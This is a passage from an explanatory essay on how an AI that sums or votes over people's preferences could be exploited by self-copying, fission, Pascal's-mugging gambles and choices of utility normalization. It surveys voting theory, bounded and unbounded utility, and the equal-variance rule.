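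The most ambitious proposal was to include everyone who *could* exist. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would make no difference, because there are far more possible variants of everybody else. Dai objected that somebody would then have to decide which possible minds are human. If "human" means close enough to some typical mind, the designers could get any result they liked by choosing which mind is typical, so they might as well use their own volitions. If they used the average of all existing minds instead, Dr. Evil could shift the average by copying himself.

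Another reader suggested basing the counting rules on what a small group of moral philosophers would agree on after reflection. Others asked who would choose the philosophers. One suggestion was to ask everybody, including the copies, what would be fair to other people. That works if the copies admit their plan is unfair, but if Dr. Evil is thoroughly evil, he might sincerely believe it is fair for him to rule.

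### Sharing one vote

Shulman and Bostrom propose a simpler rule, under which anyone who makes duplicates of themselves might have to share their own voting power with them. If Dr. Evil and his trillion copies have one vote between them, he gains no voting power by making them. The rule requires only a record of who copied whom, not a measure of similarity or a cut-off date.

They defend the rule by asking what we would do if humans could duplicate themselves. We would presumably change our constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most clones. If that change would be acceptable for humans, they argue, a similar one may be for digital minds. They suggest that societies could also require would-be parents to post a bond for their offspring's needs, or ration permits to reproduce.

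Splitting one vote among a person's copies seems the best of the rules for deciding who controls an AI, because it removes the reason to copy, but it is hard on the copies, who didn't ask to exist. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI scientist, Shriya, who duplicates herself so that one of her can work in the laboratory while the other stays home with a baby. The two soon have different memories and habits. After twenty years, giving them half a vote each would look like a penalty for how they came into the world. There is also no sharp line between copying and having a child, since parents might start from a ready-made adolescent mind and change it as much or as little as they liked.

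Sharing welfare weight in the same way would be much harsher. Suppose that Greta and her 99 copies each count for a hundredth of a person in the sum. With square-root utilities, each of them gets one ten-thousandth as much as each of the other ten people, so all hundred together get 0.1 units while the other ten get 9.99 each. A weight of a tenth per copy would give the hundred of them the 9.09 units that Greta had at the start. A more serious problem is that if all hundred were in pain, the AI would treat the pain of each as a hundredth as important as anyone else's. One can hold that copying shouldn't bring more power without holding that it makes suffering matter less.

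### Voting rules that ignore duplicates

Dr. Evil would not voluntarily disclose that he had copied himself. Online voting has a similar problem, because one person can vote under several names. Economists call a voting rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by casting the same vote again under other names. A rule satisfies *participation* if nobody does worse by voting than by staying at home. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, prove that if a rule meets both conditions, a duplicate vote does not change the result.

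To prove this, suppose a twin with exactly the same preferences as some voter joins the electorate. If the voter prefers the new outcome to the old one, the voter would gain by casting a duplicate vote, which the first condition forbids. If the twin prefers the old outcome, voting would have harmed the twin, which the second condition forbids. Since the two have the same preferences and are never indifferent between different outcomes, the outcome must be the same as before.

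Such a rule would stop Dr. Evil, but because identical votes after the first change nothing, eight billion people who want one thing would have no more influence than one person who wants another. With two options and at least one supporter for each, the rule treats every election as a tie between two voters, so it must favour one option in advance. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that no rule of this kind can treat all options alike.

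A lottery can, but it isn't much better. A 2008 result by Vincent Conitzer uses a stronger condition that also covers extra votes different from the voter's own. The fair rules that meet this condition sometimes pick an option completely at random. Otherwise they draw two options and pick the one that everybody prefers, tossing a coin if anyone disagrees. Other researchers have looked at requiring voters to give something up for each vote, which would deter duplicates but would favour the rich if voters had to give up money.

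Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, accept that one option must have an advantage and give it to the status quo by adding imaginary votes against change. Suppose two fake voters want a change and three honest voters oppose it, but two of the honest voters stay at home. A simple majority vote would pass the change two to one. With two imaginary votes added, the status quo wins three to two.

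This works only while fake voters are fairly rare. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports that honest voters can keep their power to change things if up to a third of the electorate is fake. Let σ be the fraction of voters who are fake. To stop them from forcing a change that less than half of the honest voters support, the rule must require more than (1 + σ)/2 of all votes. Honest voters cast only 1 − σ of the votes, so they can pass a change on their own only when σ is below one third. If a fifth of the voters are fake, a change needs more than 60% of all votes, and the honest voters can pass it on their own if more than three quarters of them agree.

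Dr. Evil's copies are 99.2% of the electorate, so the voting threshold would have to be 99.6% for him to need the support of about half of humanity. But humans could not pass any proposal without his votes. If the status quo is an AI that stays switched off, a deadlock would protect everyone from Dr. Evil but leave the AI unused.

All this research also assumes that a duplicate is fake, but Greta's copies are real, and if they can feel, they have a stake in the result.

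### Whether an identical copy adds anything

If a second identical copy added nothing of value, counting the copies as one would not be unjust. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

Dai had raised the question of value a year earlier in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009). In Dai's thought experiment, we all live in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it are running in perfect step without affecting each other. The people who run them are almost out of money. They can keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so a utilitarian who adds up welfare across copies should be indifferent. Dai would rather keep one for certain, and guesses that most people would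 too. On this view, extra identical copies add little value as long as one survives.

A commenter attributed the preference to ordinary risk aversion. But people are usually risk-averse about money because the hundredth dollar is worth less to them than the first. This explanation of Dai's choice would need a reason why the hundredth copy is worth less than the first, which is the point in dispute.

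Another commenter supposed that someone else has 50 more copies safely running, and found indifference more reasonable in that case. That judgment fits both views, because the choice also stops mattering if extra copies add nothing. A third option, switching off all 100 and spending the money on a party, does distinguish the views. Someone who thinks extra copies add nothing should find it just as good as the other two, since the other 50 keep running in every case. The commenter still thought it worse, and so gives extra copies some value.

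Nick Bostrom takes the opposite view from Dai's in a passage that another commenter quoted. He finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody would be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists somewhere else. Dai's intuition is about survival, while Bostrom's is about pain and seems stronger.

*Replication Ethics* (Kent 2017) compares running one life many times with running many different lives. Suppose Alice, Bob and others are 21 years old and dying, but their brains are intact and a computer could give each of them a full and happy simulated life. Copying Alice's scan is cheaper than scanning everyone. If every run of a good life adds the same value, the best use of a budget is to run Alice's simulation over and over. Kent warns that an AI with this goal might find the human life that takes the fewest resources to simulate and run it everywhere.

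Kent says one could resist this by holding that repeating Alice's life adds *nothing*, or only that it adds less than a new person's life would. Kent finds the weaker view hard to escape, though the usual reason for diminishing returns doesn't apply. Each extra orange is worth less to people because they tire of oranges, but no copy of Alice remembers the others' lives, so none can tire of the repetition. The preference for Bob might also come from fairness, because it seems wrong to give Alice a billion lives and everyone else none. In that case, a second Alice could be worth as much as the first.

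If repeating a life adds nothing, Dr. Evil's small variations shouldn't help him. Kent argues that a slightly different shade in one spot of Alice's vision, once or twice in her life, could hardly turn a worthless repetition into a valuable new life. But then a designer has to say how different two lives must be to count separately, and the answer might also reduce the value of ants, sheep or even people who live much alike. Counting copies is also difficult, because one could regard a single computer as several by imagining each of its wires split lengthwise. An AI that counted this way could apparently double the welfare of someone running on the computer by making the wires thicker.

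#### Copies and chances

Discounting copies may also interfere with how an AI weighs probabilities. *(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* imagines 100 parallel worlds. In 99 of them you gain a dollar, and in one you lose a dollar. If the 99 nearly identical winners together count for barely more than one person, the gains and losses roughly cancel, and a bet with a 99% chance of winning looks little better than a coin toss. The post reluctantly concludes that similar people must count in full.

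That conclusion follows only if probabilities are really numbers of people. In an ordinary bet there is one person and one outcome, and the 99% measures how strongly to expect that outcome. An AI could value a world with 100 identical copies no more than a world with one, and still multiply each world's value by its probability. It would then make Dai's choice in the simulation case. Oddly, no single copy gains from this choice, since each has a 1% chance of surviving either way.

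If all possible outcomes exist, as on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the separation no longer holds. Dai points out that we would then have little reason to fear death, because copies of us would live on elsewhere. Dai doesn't feel that way, and hardly anyone else does. Dai also knows of no theory that explains why nearby copies should make death matter less when copies in other branches don't.

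### Claiming the pie before the split

In the cases so far, the copies existed when they were counted. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, describe a case in which planning to divide is enough to gain weight in the sum. Six people are sharing a cherry pie. The first slice, a sixth of the pie, gives anyone 32 units of utility, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie is worth 63. Total utility is therefore highest when each person gets one slice.

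Then one of the six announces an appointment next week, at which doctors will divide him into 100 people. He claims that 100 people are therefore already sitting in his chair, and that all of them would enjoy the pie. If he gets all of it, each of the 100 gains 31 units, or 3,100 in total, while the other five lose 32 each, or 160. A maximizer of total utility hands him the pie. The average also rises, from 32 to 60 units for each of the 105 people. (Briggs and Nolan compare 29.5 with 16, which are not the two averages, but their verdict is the same.)

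He doesn't need to become 100 people to benefit. If the group moves whole slices to wherever they add the most utility, he gets a second slice if he is due to become three people, four slices if he is due to become nine, and the entire pie if he is due to become at least 33. This holds even if he has digested and forgotten the pie by the time of the appointment. But if he cancels the appointment after eating, there was only ever one of him, so an AI dividing the pie would have to predict whether he will go through with it.

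The claim rests on a view of identity that Briggs and Nolan call Multiple Occupancy, which David Lewis and several other philosophers have defended. The view solves a puzzle about what happens when one person divides into two. Both seem to have an equal claim to be the original, but they can't both be identical to the original without being identical to each other. On Lewis's account, there were two people all along, who shared a body until the division, like two roads that run together before they fork. The pie case also assumes that an AI should add up the welfare of *people*, each over a whole life, so a pleasure counts once for each person sharing the body at the time.

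These two assumptions can cause trouble without any surgery. Lewis imagines a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and changes gradually, so that after any 137 years he has nothing in common with his earlier self. Every 137-year stretch of his life could then be a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many of these overlapping stretches include his 300th birthday. Infinitely many people would then share his body that day, and ordinary people would hardly count beside them in a sum of utility.

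In another of Briggs and Nolan's cases, a patient with a week to live can use a machine that divides one person into two, both in pain. Suppose each division produces two people whose lives, taken as a whole, are 55% as good as the life before it. After ten rounds there are 1,024 people, each with a life worth 0.25% of the original, but their summed welfare is 2.6 times that of the original life. So a maximizer would keep dividing the patient. Briggs and Nolan think this is in one way worse than Parfit's world Z, because everyone here would arguably have been better off as the one undivided patient, while many people in Z would not otherwise have existed.

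Their most promising reply in the maximizer's defense is to add up the welfare of *person-stages*, the short stretches that make up a life, rather than of whole people. The man with the appointment is only one stage while he eats, so he gets one slice. The drawback is that the order of events in a life no longer matters. J. David Velleman has argued that a life that rises from misery to contentment is better than the same life run backwards, although both contain equally happy moments. A defender of stages could reject Velleman's claim, or say that how well a moment goes depends partly on what comes before and after it.

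That seems a small drawback if it gets rid of the hundred invisible guests. But it doesn't solve the problem of Dr. Evil, whose copies would each have their own stages as soon as he had the resources to run them.

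## Unbounded utility functions and the proposal to bound them

Dr. Evil needs a trillion stored copies to dominate summed utility, but someone with an unbounded utility function, meaning one with no highest possible value, may need only a tiny chance of an enormous gain. An AI unsure of its options' outcomes multiplies each possible total by its probability, so if utility has no limit, some possible gain is always large enough to make up for a small probability.

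Even the ordinary people in the 100-unit example have an unbounded utility function, √x. This caused no problem when there were only 100 units to share, but it matters once the AI assigns some probability to vastly larger amounts.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

Small probabilities often deserve weight. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, compares a charity that saves one person for certain with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people in expectation, and many donors would reasonably choose it.

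Suppose an AI can either give one unit of utility to each of 8 billion people or give one person a one-in-a-trillion chance of a much larger gain. The first option adds 8 × 10^9 units. The second adds an expected one trillionth of the person's possible gain, so the AI chooses it if that gain is more than 8 × 10^21 units, even though almost certainly nobody will get anything.

A being with very intense but limited feelings is less of a threat. If its utility can never exceed 10^15, the AI gives up the 8 billion units only for a chance of at least 1 in 125,000. An unbounded function has no such cutoff, so even a chance of 1 in 10^24 is enough if the possible gain is more than 8 × 10^33 units.

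This also makes the AI easy to exploit. In Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed, a stranger asks for a little money and promises an enormous benefit in return. In the version in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), the stranger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and offers to help quadrillions of orphans there. If utility is unbounded, the stranger can keep raising the offer until paying has the higher expected utility. Similarly, someone could tell a summing AI that they would gain 10^30 units from a city's electricity. Strong doubt wouldn't protect the city, because even a one-in-10^20 chance that the claim is true gives an expected gain of 10 billion units.

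Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why such conclusions are hard to avoid. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives you 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

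Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it would trade any certain gain for an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite one. A *timid* theory sometimes refuses a slightly lower probability of a prize no matter how much the prize grows. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. An AI that maximizes expected value is reckless if the value it assigns to outcomes is unbounded and timid if that value is bounded.

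### Gambles without a finite value

A summing AI with unbounded utilities may also be unable to calculate a total. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. Suppose the player gets 2 units of utility if this happens on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The chance of each prize is one divided by its size, so each adds exactly 1 to the expected utility. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected utility is infinite.

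If one person can play this game, the AI will let them play no matter how much utility everyone else loses, as long as the loss is finite. It also can't rank a version of the game that always gives one extra unit of utility above the original, because both have infinite expected utility. If another person faces a similar gamble with losses in place of gains, the total expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

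It doesn't help to treat infinity as the value of the game. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, point out that the game is worth more than any finite prize but always pays a finite one, so anything worth more than every finite prize is better than playing. No certain outcome could therefore be worth exactly as much as the game. (This Russell is the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, not Stuart.)

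Their example is Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with dollar prizes. Someone across town offers her a ticket for a separate game, plus $100, in exchange for hers. The taxi costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had paid, so she could have foreseen that staying home would be better.

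A reader of *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggests in reply that utilities can be unbounded as long as extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. The expected gain is finite if the chance of gaining at least *n* units falls like 1/*n*², but infinite if it falls like 1/*n*. Whether an AI's probabilities fall fast enough depends on how it assigns them. One well-known method, the Solomonoff prior, gives more probability to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can describe. Adding a few symbols to a program can make the number it describes far larger, so the possible gains grow much faster than the probabilities shrink. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* argues that a total utilitarian who uses this method gets an infinite expected utility.

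### The boundedness theorems

Standard decision theory seems to rule these problems out, because several of its axiom systems imply that utility is bounded. Leonard Savage (1954) gave axioms under which an agent's preferences determine both its probabilities and its utilities. Fishburn (1970) proved in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* that these utilities must be bounded, which Savage had not done. Fishburn had earlier written about the subject in *Bounded Expected Utility* (1967).

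The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have the same consequence if they apply to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Kosonen gives a short proof, adapted from David Kreps, that relies on the continuity axiom. If Ana prefers a wonderful prize to the sea and the sea to staying home, continuity requires that she prefer the sea to a gamble that gives her a small enough chance of the prize and otherwise leaves her at home. If her utility is unbounded, we can find prizes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and build a lottery with a 1/2 chance of the first, a 1/4 chance of the second, and so on. This lottery has infinite expected utility, and so does any gamble that gives her some chance of playing it and otherwise leaves her at home. She would therefore prefer every such gamble to the sea, which violates continuity.

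The proof needs the infinite lottery because, as *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains, an agent with unbounded utility can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if the axioms cover only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Fishburn himself, in *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975), gave axioms that allow some infinite lotteries with finite expected utility without forcing utility to be bounded. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* removes the bound by dropping Savage's requirement that an agent can rank every pair of options. *Utility need not be bounded* also revises Savage's axioms, and argues that it is circular to prefer the originals because they imply a bound.

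These alternatives show that a rational agent's utility need not be bounded in every sense. They are less useful to an AI that has to act, because if its own probabilities produce a St. Petersburg lottery, a theory that excludes that lottery provides no guidance on what to do about it.

The theorems also bound the utility function that describes a person's choices, which need not measure their welfare. Suppose Ben's welfare *w* has no upper limit, but his choices under risk follow the utility function *w*/(*w* + 1), which never reaches 1. A welfare of 9 gives him a utility of 0.9, and a welfare of 999 gives him 0.999. Ben satisfies the axioms, yet an AI that adds up welfare would count his 999 in full. The theorems limit welfare only if we accept what the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one option is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives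 them at least as much expected welfare.

The theorems also do not determine how high the bound is or how one person's bound compares with another's, because the unit of each utility function is still arbitrary.

### Three things to bound

The proposal to bound utility could mean that each person's utility function has its own bound, that all functions have the same bound, or that the social total has a bound.

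Bounding each individual's utility does not by itself prevent a utility monster. If one being's utility runs from 0 to 1,000 and everyone else's from 0 to 1, raising the being from 0 to 1,000 outweighs lowering 999 people from 1 to 0. The being can also dominate when resources are divisible. If 100 units are split between ten people with utility *x*/(*x* + 1) and a being with utility 1,000*x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the number of units each receives, maximizing the sum gives the being 83.3 units and each person 1.67.

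The bound does reduce the harm to other people when resources are plentiful, because the being eventually gains very little from each extra unit. With 10,000 units to distribute, the being still gets about three quarters, but each person gets about 240 units and reaches 99.6% of their maximum possible utility.

Even this depends on the AI knowing the being's ceiling. Suppose the AI assigns probability 1/2 to a ceiling of 2, 1/4 to a ceiling of 4, 1/8 to a ceiling of 8, and so on. Every function the AI considers possible is bounded, but the expected ceiling is infinite, so the St. Petersburg problem returns.

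A common bound works much better. If every function runs from 0 to 1, as Hibbard's scores do, a one-in-a-trillion chance for one person is worth at most a trillionth of a unit of utility. In the 100-unit example, suppose the being's utility is *x*/(*x* + *k*), where a larger *k* means the being needs more resources to approach the ceiling. Whatever *k* is, the being gets at most 20.2 of the 100 units. The functions need a common floor as well as a common ceiling, because otherwise a being that could suffer without limit could still receive nearly all the resources to relieve its suffering.

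The third proposal, bounding the total, doesn't solve Nozick's case. An AI could maximize the expected value of *T*/(*T* + *K*), where *T* is everyone's summed welfare and *K* is a constant. This fraction never exceeds 1, but it always rises with *T*, so when the outcomes are certain the AI ranks them as before. The division that gives 90.9 units to the being whose welfare is 10√x still ranks higher, because its total is 104.9 rather than 60.3. The cap changes only how the AI handles risk. With *K* at 10 billion, one unit of welfare for each of 8 billion people scores 0.44, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of a gain of any size scores at most a trillionth.

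#### Bounded individuals in unbounded numbers

Bounding each person's utility doesn't bound the total, because the number of people can still grow, as with Dr. Evil's copies. Instead of promising one person 8 × 10^21 units, Pascal's mugger can promise to create more than 8 × 10^21 people with a utility of 1 each. At a one-in-a-trillion chance, this again outweighs one unit for each of 8 billion people. There is also a version of the St. Petersburg game that has a 1/2 chance of creating two happy people, a 1/4 chance of creating four, and so on.

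As Kosonen notes, we can't be certain that the universe is too small for such numbers, and an AI that gives even a tiny probability to an unlimited population faces the same problem. The AI can avoid reckless gambles on huge numbers by capping the total, but it would still favor making copies whenever the outcome is certain.

### The price of a ceiling

When utility is bounded, further gains add very little once a person is near the maximum. Suppose a person's utility from *y* more years of happy life is *y*/(*y* + 100). Ten billion years bring them within a hundred-millionth of the maximum, so 10^80 years would add less than that. If a fair coin toss decides whether they get ten billion happy years or an hour of misery, increasing the prize to 10^80 years wouldn't justify making the misery one second longer, as long as that second lowers their utility by more than a hundred-millionth of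 a unit. Beckstead and Thomas use a similar example to argue that bounds require implausibly extreme caution.

A lower bound on total utility makes the AI undervalue extra suffering. Kosonen describes a coin toss in which heads creates many unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. If the total on heads is already close to the lower bound, the AI would accept a vast number of additional unhappy lives on heads in return for a second lollipop on tails. This seems worse than undervaluing extra happiness. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower bound, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

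A capped total also makes the AI's choices depend on things it can't affect. Suppose there is a 98% chance that past lives already bring the total to 99*K*, and a 2% chance that the total is zero. One policy adds *K*, but only in the first case. Another adds a hundredth of *K*, but only in the second. The second policy has about twice the expected value (0.000198 against 0.000097), even though it has a 98% chance of adding nothing.

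#### Overruling everyone

Kosonen's main objection to capping the total is that the AI will sometimes reject an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, judged by the risks each person faces in advance. Suppose Alice can keep a welfare of 1 or toss a coin for 2.5 or 0.5. The AI's capped total is *T*/(*T* + 1), where *T* is total welfare, and Alice has the same attitude to risk, so her utility is *w*/(*w* + 1), where *w* is her own welfare. She prefers the coin toss because its expected utility is 0.524, compared with 0.5 for keeping what she has. If she were the only person alive, the AI would agree.

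We can now add other people whose lives Alice's choice doesn't affect. Their combined welfare happens to be 9 if her coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

| Alice's choice | Heads: total and score | Tails: total and score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 10, scoring 0.909 | 1, scoring 0.500 | 0.705 |
| Gamble | 11.5, scoring 0.920 | 0.5, scoring 0.333 | 0.627 |

The AI now forbids the gamble because Alice's winnings would come when the total is already high, even though forbidding it benefits nobody. Kosonen proves that, whatever Alice's attitude to risk, such conflicts arise whenever the total has both a ceiling and a floor and there is no limit on how much welfare other people may have.

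Harsanyi's theorem suggests that an AI maximizing a capped total will sometimes go against unanimous preferences, since a capped total isn't a weighted sum of individual utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that if the AI violates the principle of respecting unanimous preferences only by up to some fixed amount, the function it maximizes must stay within half that amount of a weighted sum. A cap that moves the total far from any weighted sum must therefore sometimes violate the principle by a large amount.

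Bounding each person's utility function avoids this conflict if it only rescales a function that was already bounded. But if a designer cuts off Alice's utility at 1, the AI will count any prize above that level as worth only 1 and turn down gambles she would accept.

#### Where to put it

No one has a convincing way to choose how high the bound should be. If *K* is the total welfare of everyone alive today, the present world scores 0.5 and a world with a thousand times as much welfare scores 0.999. The AI would then refuse a coin toss between that world and extinction, which may seem wise. But it would also give almost the same score to a future with a thousand times today's welfare as to one with a million times. Raising *K* widens the gap between those scores, but also makes the AI more willing to pay Pascal's mugger.

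### The price of having none

Rejecting a bound also creates problems, even for someone who doesn't maximize expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any reckless theory must give up at least one of three principles. The first is transitivity, which the devil's swaps relied on. The second is that one option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good no matter what happens. The third is that one option is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other. Lin's trouble came from violating the third, since an unplayed ticket is better than every result it could have.

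Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a century for certain, the same chance of living forever must be too. An AI that reasons this way would sacrifice any finite good for the slightest chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas allow that our intuitions about enormous payoffs may be unreliable, much as Parfit doubted our ability to imagine the utility monster's life. That doubt weakens the intuition against taking the devil's last few tickets, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the principles.

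Rejecting a bound also does not guarantee respect for the risks each person faces. *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell, 2020) considers the principle that two prospects are equally good overall if they offer every possible person the same chances of the same welfare. It uses a version of the St. Petersburg game to show that this principle conflicts with other central principles about what makes outcomes better.

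One could instead keep utilities unbounded and ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton more recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. Monton's threshold is too low to stop an AI from sacrificing 8 billion people's units for a one-in-a-trillion chance.

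Higher thresholds are dangerous when many people face the same small risk. Suppose a policy gives each of 8 billion people a moment's pleasure and a 1 in 20,000 chance of death. By Buffon's threshold, each person should ignore the risk and welcome the policy, but it would kill about 400,000 people. An AI that applied the threshold to outcomes for the whole population would count these deaths and reject the policy, overruling the preference that everyone reached by applying the same threshold to their own risk. Kosonen concludes that such conflicts give us no reason to choose bounded utility over ignoring small probabilities, because both approaches can conflict with unanimous preferences.

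## Putting every person on the same scale

A common floor and ceiling restrained the utility monster more than separate bounds for each individual did. The usual way to set them is to assign 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best, then place everything else in between according to their choices under risk. This is one form of normalization, which means rescaling everyone's utility function by a common rule before adding. If all the scales are equally long, nobody can outweigh anyone else just by caring more about everything.

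### The 0-to-1 rule

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) is the best-known defence of this rule. It starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that society's choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two, so the strength of their preferences can't count. Dhillon and Mertens weaken mainly that condition and prove that the only method satisfying the revised list is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them.

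Rescaling also has a practical advantage. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that under a plain sum, a person who reports the highest utility for every item gets every item. After rescaling, multiplying all of one's reported utilities by a thousand does not change who gets what.

The rule removes the first being's advantage in the 100-unit example. If each individual can receive anything from no units to all 100, rescaling turns both the ten people's √x and the being's 10√x into √x/10, so the AI gives all eleven 9.09 units each.

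Rescaling is much harsher on the being with utility 10x, whose function becomes x/100. Each further unit now adds 0.01 for the being, and a person gains more than that from each further unit until they have 25. With only 100 units to divide, each person gets 10 and the being gets nothing. The being with utility 0.1x also gets nothing, because its rescaled function is the same. If the original numbers were on a common scale, the AI gives nothing to the 10x being even though it would have gained the most from almost every unit. A patient whose health improves in proportion to the amount of an expensive treatment they receive could have a utility function of the same shape, and giving them nothing may be harder to accept than giving a monster nothing.

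The rule also reduces the influence of wealth. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* describes a seller who would charge students $20 and adults $35 if allowed to set separate prices, and would otherwise charge everyone $30. Measured in dollars, consumers gain more in total from the single price ($82,500) than from separate prices ($71,250). On a 0-to-1 scale, switching from separate prices to the single price raises adults from 0.25 to 0.33 but lowers students from 0.25 to 0.06, so separate prices have the higher sum when there are equal numbers of students and adults.

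### A person who wants exactly one thing

Other rules look just as fair. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, quote Amartya Sen's 1970 remark that one could instead set each person's worst option at 0 and make the utilities of all their options add up to 1. They propose choosing between such rules by asking which gives everyone "equal say". They focus on people who are unsure which moral theory is right, but they think the arguments also bear on comparisons between people.

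They reject the 0-to-1 rule because it depends only on the two ends of each person's scale. In an adapted version of their example, one person cares only about whether an option involves lying. Another cares only about total welfare, on a scale that runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A lie would save a family of five. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy one is good, saving them is worth 5 parts in 20 billion of the second person's scale. The one opponent of lying therefore outweighs nearly 4 billion people who would tell the lie.

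MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give everyone's utility function the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean. They imagine that each person starts out indifferent between all options and is allowed to move the same distance away from indifference. If we measure that distance as in ordinary geometry, everyone's utility function ends up with the same variance.

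Thomas Cederborg, who described the fanatics' leverage under CEV, noticed in 2025 that an AI using this rule could hand complete control to one person with extremely particular preferences. Suppose the AI gives *N* options equal weight, and this person, Felix, wants exactly one of them and is indifferent between the others. Since one option in *N* is at the top of his scale, his variance is *g*² × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*), where *g* is the gap between his favourite and the rest after rescaling. Setting the variance to 1 gives *g* = *N*/√(*N* − 1), which is very close to √*N* when *N* is large. For someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half, the variance is *g*²/4, so the gap is 2.

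If 8 billion people of this second kind all dislike Felix's favourite, moving from an option they all like to his favourite lowers their total utility by 16 billion. His favourite is still chosen once √*N* is more than 16 billion, or *N* is more than about 2.6 × 10^20. Just 68 independent yes-or-no decisions are enough to generate that many options. If only ten office colleagues of this kind oppose him, his favourite is chosen once there are more than 400 options.

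This happens because a variance of 1 fixes the total of each person's squared distances from their mean utility at *N*, the number of options. An ordinary person's total is spread evenly, so each option sits 1 above or below the mean. Nearly all of Felix's total comes from a single option, which sits almost √*N* above the mean. He dominates the summed utility because so few outcomes would please him, even if he wants them only mildly.

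Other ways of equalizing people's scales favor Felix even more. Two of those in the table come from MacAskill and colleagues, who find them better than the 0-to-1 rule on their test cases. The last one is Sen's.

| What the rule makes equal for everyone | Felix's gap | Each opponent's gap | Options Felix needs to outvote 8 billion | Yes-or-no decisions that generate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best | 1 | 1 | No number is enough | None |
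| Variance | √*N* | 2 | 2.6 × 10^20 | 68 |
| Average distance between two options | *N*/2 | 2 | 32 billion | 35 |
| Average distance from the median option | *N* | 2 | 16 billion | 34 |
| Sum of all utilities, with the worst at 0 | 1 | 2/*N* | 16 billion | 34 |

Under the 0-to-1 rule, Felix counts once, like everybody else.

A defender of equal variance can reply that no human being is much like Felix, who, if he can't have his favourite, doesn't mind whether he is tortured or blissfully happy. Suppose Felix also has ordinary tastes, so that half of all options are better for him than the other half by one unit of his own utility. He can then outvote 8 billion people only if he wants his favourite about 8 billion times as much as that ordinary improvement, however many options there are. This reply seems good for humans, but it is weaker if the sum includes digital minds, since it would be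 easy to write a program with a single exact goal and no other preferences.

Weighting the options unequally doesn't help much either. MacAskill and colleagues would weight each option by how probable it seemed before any evidence. If Felix's favourite has a small weight *p*, his gap is about 1/√*p*, so he outvotes everyone else when *p* is below about 4 × 10^−21. Any fully described future probably has a far smaller weight than that.

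Equal variance gives Felix an equal say on average over many decisions. If an AI repeatedly chose between a few randomly drawn options, his favourite would hardly ever be among them, and he would have no influence when it wasn't. But a very powerful AI may be able to choose from nearly all the options at once. In Cederborg's example, the AI chooses a successor AI, and Felix cares only that it be the exact one he has in mind. Felix could then dictate that choice, and through it all the later decisions.

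### Narrowing one's concerns

The 0-to-1 rule stops Felix from gaining weight in the sum by being hard to please, but people can still gain weight on one question by caring less about the others. Suppose eleven people face twenty yes-or-no questions, and each question accounts for a twentieth of each person's range. Hana agrees with the other ten on nineteen questions and disagrees with all of them on the last, where she loses by 0.5 to 0.05.

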